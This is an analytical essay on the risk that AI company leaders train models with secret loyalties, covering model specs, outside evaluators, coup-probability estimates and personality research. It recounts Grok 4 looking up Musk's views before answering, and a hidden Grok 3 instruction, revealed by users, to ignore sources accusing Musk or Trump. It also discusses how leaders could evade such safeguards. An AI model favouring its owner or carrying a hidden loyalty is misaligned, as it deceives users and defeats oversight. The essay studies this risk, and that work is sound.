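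It is also hard to know how much a warning like this reveals about the person who gives it. Anthropic presents itself as the careful company, so its chief executive loses little by sounding worried. Musk's record is a reason for caution, since he wrote in April 2016 that no company or person should control AI, and seventeen months later he was asking for initial control of OpenAI. He may have been sincere both times, if he saw himself as the exception or as the safest person to have control. Still, a leader who has publicly invited scrutiny will find it more embarrassing to refuse it later.

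### Can a company bind the person who runs it?

Anthropic also addresses this concern in the constitution it published in January 2026, its version of a model specification, which directs Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic". The reasoning closely resembles the argument from cooperation, since Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of the many hands that a power grab has traditionally needed. Claude should judge whether someone's use of power is legitimate by considering how they acquired it, whether courts, elections or other institutions can hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. A secret loyalty would fail at least the last test.

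OpenAI's Model Spec is less direct about models refusing OpenAI. In the December 2025 version, OpenAI says that humanity should control how AI is used and shaped, and promises not to let its models be used to erode participation in civic processes. The document also forbids models to pursue goals beyond those their instructions entail, and gives OpenAI's own revenue as an example of a forbidden goal. A model secretly loyal to OpenAI's chief executive would break that rule.

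These rules govern models, so a leader who controlled the training could avoid them by using a model that had never learned them, or a helpful-only version. Anthropic acknowledges that its constitution covers its generally available models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it. Both companies also tell their models not to report wrongdoing to outsiders on their own initiative. There are sensible reasons for this, since a model could easily misread a situation, but it means that if a model refused an executive's request, the executive might be the only person who knew about the request.

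The rules can still affect a leader through other people. An engineer who found a suspicious training run could point to a published document that forbids it. If a model turned out to serve the leader, customers and investors who had relied on the document would have stronger grounds to complain. So exposure would harm the leader more than if the company had promised nothing.

OpenAI's history gives some idea of how well founding promises last. In November 2015 Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released anything that might compromise the safety of humanity. The draft announcements they exchanged the next month described a non-profit with no obligation to make money, and warned against concentrating AI in too few hands. By 2026 OpenAI was mainly a business in which the non-profit held a stake of roughly a quarter, though it still appointed the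 board. The founders may have had good reasons for the change. OpenAI argues that research on this scale costs far more than donors would give. But the founders changed the arrangement themselves, and Musk's attempt to hold them to the original one failed because he acted too late, so it is still unknown whether a court would enforce such a promise.

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to having independent evaluators work inside the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. These evaluators could do more than a written rule, since they might notice something that a model had no way of reporting, but how much more depends on what they can see. Even with the same access as employees, they might not be able to read the chief executive's conversations with the company's models or inspect every training run. The commitments are also voluntary,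 so the executives could presumably send the evaluators away, though doing so would probably raise questions.

So a determined leader could probably get around these commitments, which would mostly make the attempt easier to notice. They are still some evidence about motive, because an executive who already planned to make models secretly loyal to himself would have little reason to invite inspectors unless he was confident they would miss the secret loyalty.

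### Grok looks up its owner's opinions

The closest example of a model serving its owner is Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI. Shortly after xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. While it worked, the screen displayed "Considering Elon Musk's views". Gizmodo reported that it consulted 29 of Musk's posts and 35 web pages before answering "Israel". Of these 64 sources, 54 concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025).

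Others soon confirmed this behaviour. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reports that he paid for his own account and saw it on his first attempt, when the model searched X, Musk's social network, for Musk's posts containing words such as "Israel" and "Gaza". The news site TechCrunch found the same behaviour on several other controversial topics. Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* describes a screenshot, shared by users, in which Grok's reasoning included the sentence "alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered". Howard noticed that less sensitive questions didn't prompt the search.

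Nobody found an instruction telling Grok to look up Musk's views. In the text it supplied before each conversation, xAI told Grok to look for sources representing all sides. Willison suspected that the behaviour was unintended. He thought Grok looked up the owner's views when asked for its opinion because it had information about who built it and who owned that company. xAI gave much the same explanation a few days later, saying that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, then looked for what xAI or Musk had said so as to agree with the company. The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025) reports that xAI also said this wasn't "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that it was working on a fix to the model.

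This falls well short of a secret loyalty, even on the broad definition that Kwon and colleagues use. xAI hadn't announced the behaviour, but Grok displayed its searches to anyone who asked the right question, and outsiders noticed within days. It is doubtful that Grok advanced Musk's interests, since repeating his public opinions isn't the same as working for him. There is no sign that it favoured him in any other task. Most importantly, nobody has established that anyone deliberately trained it to behave this way.

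Musk is open about shaping Grok to challenge what he regards as the technology industry's "woke" orthodoxy. *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*, an Associated Press article in The Journal, treats Grok's searches for his views as a separate problem. A company that openly gives its chatbot a political slant may deserve criticism, but its users know about the slant.

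An incident five months earlier is in one respect more troubling, because somebody had plainly written a rule that protected the owner and had told nobody outside the company. In February 2025 users got Grok 3 to reveal an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said that an employee had added it without asking, that Musk had no part in it, and that the company had removed it. The instruction was a line of text rather than a trained disposition, and the model repeated it to anyone who asked. But if Babuschkin's account is right, a model can end up favouring its owner because an employee guesses what would please him, without any order from the top.

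Both of xAI's explanations are plausible, which makes a more serious case harder to investigate. If models sometimes defer to their owners by accident, or because of an overeager employee, then finding a model that favours its chief executive doesn't prove that he arranged it. A guilty leader could give the same explanations, so an innocent one might struggle to clear his name. Investigators would need evidence about how the model was trained and who ordered that training.

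### No order has come to light

These emails, interviews and experiments show that several people who run AI companies have feared what a rival might do with AGI, and that Musk, at least, wanted a lot of control for himself. None of the evidence shows an executive ordering anyone to make a model secretly loyal.

The absence of an order to make a model secretly loyal is weaker evidence about the early years than it might seem. In 2017 nobody could have trained a model to pursue one man's interests flexibly and in secret, so the OpenAI founders' emails couldn't have contained a serious plan to do it. OpenAI is also the only leading AI company whose private correspondence the public has seen in any depth. There is no comparable collection from Google DeepMind, Meta or Anthropic, and OpenAI's messages came out because lawyers wanted them for a lawsuit between two of its founders about something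 else.

On the other hand, these executives were willing to put their thoughts about control in writing. Musk set out his voting arithmetic in an email while exhausted, and Sutskever and Brockman used the word "dictator" about Musk in a message to him. If they had discussed a secret-loyalty scheme with each other, they would probably have left some trace of it. A leader who discussed one only with an AI system might also leave a trace, but it would be in company records that outsiders seldom see.

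## How likely is it that some leader would act on these motives?

There are no known cases of an executive ordering a secret loyalty, so researchers can't calculate how likely it is. A few have published guesses, but most of these are about a leader taking over a country, which is a much bigger event than planting a loyalty in a model.

The team behind Kastner's scenario at the AI Futures Project put the chance of a chief executive using AI to become dictator at between 2 and 20 per cent. The range reflects disagreement within the team. All the guesses assume that AI systems don't seize power for themselves first, so someone who puts the risk of an AI takeover at 50 per cent would halve them. The team says the chance is higher if one also counts small groups who seize power together.

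On the AXRP podcast in August 2025, Tom Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10 per cent, though he added that "it's very made up". The figure covers a coup by a president as well as one by a company leader. He thinks it fairly likely that only a few companies will build superintelligent systems, and that their chief executives will use them to gain somewhat more influence. He is less sure that an executive would do something egregious, because a secret loyalty might be "a step too far" or safeguards might be in place by then. He is also unsure that the scheme would work. He suggested 40 per cent for each of these last two steps, which multiply to 16 per cent, and called the result roughly 10. He then wondered whether it should be higher, because a coup could come from either a president or a company.

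Davidson didn't give a separate probability for either route. A company leader would have to keep the loyalty secret and also get it into the armed forces' systems. Davidson expects the military to use hundreds of specialised systems rather than one general-purpose model for every drone and robot, with contractors reviewing the designs and officers already looking out for Chinese interference. He doubts that anyone can predict whether a loyalty would spread through all of that. He worries more about China and Russia, where the head of state already has much of the power he would need.

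These obstacles lower the chance of a coup, but they wouldn't stop a leader who only wanted to keep his job. Published estimates of the chance of a coup leave him out, since he might plant a secret loyalty without ever attempting one. They also include people who wouldn't need a secret loyalty, such as a dictator with exclusive access to AI. If the chance of a coup is 10 per cent, the chance that somebody plants a secret loyalty could therefore be higher or lower than that.

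### States or executives?

Davidson and colleagues think a leader inside an AI project is the person most likely to plant a secret loyalty. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne instead rank nation states as the most likely attackers and insiders as moderately likely, although they add that executives "may face unprecedented temptation or pressure" if AI capabilities jump suddenly.

The two rankings partly cover different things. Banerjee and Aarne consider any secret tampering with a model, including crude backdoors and sabotage that makes it less capable, while Davidson and colleagues consider only flexible loyalties that serve someone's interests. A hostile state, unlike the head of the company that sells the model, has an obvious reason to make an American model less capable.

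The two reports also focus on different periods. While people still train the models, a foreign intelligence service has an advantage over a chief executive because it is used to recruiting accomplices. It loses that advantage once AI systems do the research. Banerjee and Aarne's warning about temptation concerns this later period, which Davidson and colleagues mostly write about.

States have secretly sabotaged important technology before. The Stuxnet worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, and the Triton malware attacked the safety systems of a petrochemical plant. No executive has a comparable record with AI. Whether states or executives seem more likely to act therefore depends on whether one judges by track record, which favors states, or by who would find it easiest, which favors executives.

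The disagreement is smaller when the subject and the period are the same. Banerjee's May 2026 essay dealt only with secret loyalties. He was most concerned about company leaders and states, and didn't rank one above the other. He expects several states to have agents inside the leading companies by the time AI automates research. A state could also recruit or blackmail an executive, in which case both rankings would be right.

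Neither ranking covers people below the top in much detail. Daniel Filan suggested on AXRP that the head of a company's alignment team would be very well placed to plant a loyalty. Davidson had been thinking more of the staff who shape a model's character late in training. Banerjee and Aarne mention junior researchers, whose work attracts less notice than an executive's. The people who could try therefore outnumber the chief executives.

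### Ten leaders at 2 per cent

Even if each leader is unlikely to act on these motives, the chance that at least one of them will can be substantial. If n leaders each act with probability p, and their decisions are independent, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For ten leaders at 2 per cent each, it is about 18 per cent, and for twenty-five leaders at 1 per cent each, it is about 22 per cent.

The same formula can convert an estimate for the whole group into a chance for each leader. If Davidson's first 40 per cent is the chance that some company leader does something egregious and nobody prevents it, and there are ten such leaders, then the chance for each is about 5 per cent. The AI Futures Project's range works out at 0.2 to 2.2 per cent for each of ten chief executives, but that is the chance of becoming dictator, which is much harder than attempting it.

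But leaders' decisions aren't independent, because they all depend on whether the technology works, how good the auditors are and how closely the government is watching. Leaders also aren't equally likely to act, since some are more ambitious, less secure or less scrupulous than others. The table uses illustrative numbers to show how much this matters. Each leader's average chance of acting is 2 per cent in every row except the second.

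| Assumption | Chance that at least one leader acts |
|---|---|
| Ten leaders at 2 per cent each, independent | 18 per cent |
| Twenty-five leaders at 1 per cent each, independent | 22 per cent |
| Only three leaders ever have the opportunity, at 2 per cent each | 6 per cent |
| Nine leaders at 0.1 per cent and one at 19.1 per cent | 20 per cent |
| A 10 per cent chance that conditions allow it, and then 20 per cent for each of ten leaders | 9 per cent |

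Differences in how likely each leader is to act barely change the overall chance that at least one will, but they do affect how to respond. If nearly all the risk comes from one leader, vouching for the other nine achieves very little. Shared conditions have a larger effect on the overall chance. They halve it in the last row because leaders who act at all tend to do so in the same circumstances, which also means that several might act at once.

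Leaders' fear of one another could raise the overall probability, because one suspected attempt might make others more likely. The number of leaders with a real opportunity is also uncertain. It might be three if only a few companies automate their research, or several dozen if the count includes deputies and everyone who holds these jobs over the next decade.

### Wanting, trying and succeeding

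A leader might want a secretly loyal model but never try to get one, or might try and fail. Suppose that 30 per cent of leaders want one, 10 per cent of those try to get one, and 30 per cent of those who try succeed. Then 3 per cent of all leaders try and 0.9 per cent succeed. Among ten leaders acting independently, there would be a 26 per cent chance that at least one tries and a 9 per cent chance that at least one succeeds.

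People who disagree about the danger may be thinking of different steps. Most of the evidence from emails and interviews is about the first step, wanting control, and it shows that some executives want it badly. Technical experiments are about the last step. There is very little evidence about the middle step, in which someone who wants control decides to do something terrible to get it.

The steps also affect each other. Someone who plots carefully will wait until he expects to succeed, so attempts can be rare but often successful. Coups follow this pattern. According to *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, there have been 491 attempts worldwide since 1950, and about half succeeded. The success rate is this high because plotters with poor prospects mostly don't try.

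### What personality research can and can't tell

If power attracts people who are unusually vain or callous, each leader might be more likely than an ordinary person to act on these motives. *It's all about me* (Chatterjee and Hambrick, 2007), the study closest to AI executives, covers 111 chief executives of computer hardware and software companies between 1992 and 2004. Without interviewing the executives themselves, the researchers inferred narcissism from how prominent a chief executive's photograph was in the annual report, how much press releases featured him, how often he said "I" in interviews, and how far his pay exceeded that of the next best-paid executive.

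The more narcissistic chief executives changed strategy more and made more and larger acquisitions. Their companies had bigger wins and bigger losses, but on average did no better or worse than others. Chatterjee and Hambrick conclude that such leaders favour bold actions that attract attention. A secret loyalty is bold, but it attracts attention only if it goes wrong, so these leaders may prefer more visible kinds of power.

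Such measures may not capture narcissism well. Pavlína Honsová, a psychologist who worked on a newer meta-analysis, says many studies used unreliable methods, such as the size of a chief executive's signature, according to the Prague University of Economics and Business. A review of 43 studies that used measures like Chatterjee and Hambrick's found that 37, covering about 95 per cent of the chief executives, either had unacceptable reliability or reported no evidence of reliability.

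*Narcissism and Destructive Leadership* (2025) combines 24 samples with 5,498 participants and finds a correlation of 0.44 between a leader's narcissism and destructive leadership. That is fairly strong for personality research, though it leaves about four-fifths of the variation unexplained. Destructive leadership in such studies usually means behavior such as bullying or belittling staff, which is very different from deceiving a board for years.

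The evidence linking psychopathy to leadership is weaker than many people assume. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 92 studies, Landay, Harms and Marcus Credé found that people with psychopathic tendencies were only slightly more likely to become leaders. Credé told Medical Xpress (2018) that there was "simply no evidence" that psychopaths staff every executive suite. The link also depends on how leadership is measured. *Motivation to Lead as Mediator of Relations Between the Dark Triad* notes that psychopathy was linked to the number of leadership positions people had held but not to their peers' ratings of them as informal leaders.

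*Correlates of psychopathic personality traits in everyday life*, a survey of 3,387 people, found that the number of leadership positions people had held had a correlation of 0.13 with overall psychopathy scores, 0.15 with fearless dominance (a mixture of boldness and social confidence), and 0.05 with coldheartedness. So leadership seems to go with boldness more than with lack of feeling, though lack of feeling would probably matter more in a decision to betray colleagues.

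In *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021) give a more alarming estimate, that 12.9 per cent of people in their company samples were psychopaths, against 1.9 per cent in community samples. But the company figure comes from only 668 people in three studies, and the plausible range runs from 3 to 25 per cent. One study covered American managers and executives, another covered Australian purchasing professionals, and the third covered the staff of an Australian advertising agency, nearly half of whom were in junior jobs. With the standard clinical checklist, which usually requires an interview, the estimate for the general population falls to 1.2 per cent.

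None of these studies examined the heads of leading AI companies, who differ from ordinary managers in ways that could make them more or less likely to act on these motives. Many are founders who have persuaded investors to put billions into an unproven idea, which takes more boldness than ordinary management. Some also took up AI because they thought it dangerous. More importantly, a leader doesn't need a personality disorder to plant a secret loyalty, because being sure that he is saving the world removes a restraint, just as feeling no guilt does. Nathan Reeves, in the story by Davidson and colleagues, plants one because he is worried about weapons.

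### Officers who feared for their jobs

Military coups may be a better comparison, because the officers who lead them have actually tried to seize power. Some did so to protect their own positions. On 12 October 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, who was flying home from Sri Lanka. Army commanders refused to accept the replacement and arrested Sharif, and Musharraf was running the country by the next morning. Idi Amin overthrew Uganda's president in January 1971, when he had reason to expect the president to have him arrested.

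Political scientists have long studied such motives in coup-makers. William Thompson listed military coups between 1946 and 1970 for his 1973 study of coup-makers' grievances. "Corporate" grievances are those officers have on behalf of the armed forces as an institution, for example over budgets or political interference. *Corporate Coup-Maker Grievances And Types Of Regime Targets* uses 229 coups from the same period to test whether such grievances appear more often when officers overthrow civilians than when they overthrow other officers. It found no significant difference worldwide, and only the Asian coups gave the idea real support. Corporate grievances resemble a founder's wish to keep his company out of government hands more than his wish to keep his own job.

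The number of coup attempts gives a rough base rate. The 491 attempts since 1950 took place over more than 12,000 country-years, or about 4 per country per century. But only a few people in each country could have led one. If there were 20 such officers at any time, each had about a 0.2 per cent chance of trying in a given year, or 2 per cent over ten years at the top. If there were 100, the ten-year chance was 0.4 per cent. The numbers of officers are guesses, but these estimates suggest that people who command soldiers rarely turn them on the government.

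Military officers are an imperfect comparison for AI executives. Most coup attempts happen in poor or unstable countries, while the leading American AI companies are in an old democracy, where coups are very rare. An officer has to commit himself openly, in a single night, and may die if he fails. A company leader could quietly make a model loyal to himself, tell himself it was only a precaution and wait for years, so the first step is easier for him. But he would have to arrange that loyalty in advance, while Musharraf already had the army's loyalty when Sharif dismissed him.

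We can't learn much about private companies from coup data either. Powell and Thyne (2011), who compiled the most widely used list, count only attempts by people in the armed forces, the security services or the civilian government, so their list would exclude an attempt by the head of an AI company.

### The case for doubt

Thousands of chief executives have lost their jobs over the past few decades, and nearly all of them hired a lawyer, took a severance payment and left. They could have resisted illegally by bugging the boardroom, blackmailing a director or destroying records that a successor would need. In 2006 Hewlett-Packard was in the headlines for weeks because investigators working for the company had tricked telephone companies into handing over directors' call records to trace a leak. It was a scandal because companies so rarely do such things. A secret loyalty would be a far graver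 deception and would require months or years of planning and secrecy, so there is no obvious reason to expect it from leaders who don't commit these lesser offences.

Kastner's scenario doesn't estimate how likely this is, since it assumes a power-hungry chief executive. Vivid details can make such a story seem more likely, even though each added detail makes the whole sequence less probable because everything in it has to happen.

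The estimates also come from a small circle of researchers who read one another's drafts. Kastner draws heavily on the report by Davidson and colleagues, and thanks all three of its authors as well as Banerjee. Banerjee and Aarne cite Kastner's scenario when they warn about executives. Banerjee's later essay thanks Davidson. Forethought, where Davidson works, reports that its research was one of the main influences on the careers organisation 80,000 Hours' new ranking of world problems, which puts extreme power concentration second. The agreement among these researchers is therefore closer to one shared view than to several independent ones, and they chose the subject because it worried them.

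These specialists may still be right. Most new dangers have only a few specialists at first, and these ones openly say that their estimates deserve little confidence. But the estimates of 2 to 20 per cent and 10 per cent are best treated as roughly one opinion. Nobody in the circle has a track record of predicting coups by company leaders, because no such coup has happened.

### Ambition and opportunity

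One reply to the sceptics is that AI executives aren't a random sample of managers, because the competition for these jobs favours people who want them very much. Even a weak link between a trait and success can matter at the top. Suppose that 2 per cent of people have a trait to a marked degree, and that the trait has a correlation of 0.13 with reaching high positions, the same as the correlation found between psychopathy scores and the number of positions held. If the link held all the way up, about 5 per cent of the most successful 0.1 per cent of people would have the trait to that degree, more than double the ordinary rate. Selection for ambition makes it fairly likely that a group of ten leaders includes a bad one, without making the typical leader dangerous.

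A stronger reply is that the good record of chief executives comes from companies in which any serious crime needed help from people who might talk. Reviews of corporate misconduct, such as *CEO Wrongdoing* (Schnatterly et al., 2018), commonly look at pressure, opportunity and rationalisation together, and automated research could increase all three. A leader might be under threat from a board or a government, have AI systems that could carry out the scheme without telling anyone, and believe that the future of humanity depends on his staying in charge, a combination that few of the executives who left without resisting had.

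How much this changes the total depends on how strongly people respond to temptation. If each of ten leaders has a 0.5 per cent chance of acting while his staff are human, the chance that at least one acts is 5 per cent. If better opportunities raised each leader's chance to 5 per cent, the total would be 40 per cent, which is close to what Davidson's first step implies.

No evidence yet shows how large that increase is. Many people resist temptation even when they could get away with it, and better monitoring may remove the opportunity before it becomes serious. The argument is also hard to test, because its supporters can explain any amount of good behaviour so far by saying that the real opportunity hasn't arrived. Their case would be stronger if they could show that leaders who already have more freedom, such as founders whom nobody can dismiss or executives with unmonitored access to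 the strongest models, abuse it more often than other leaders do.
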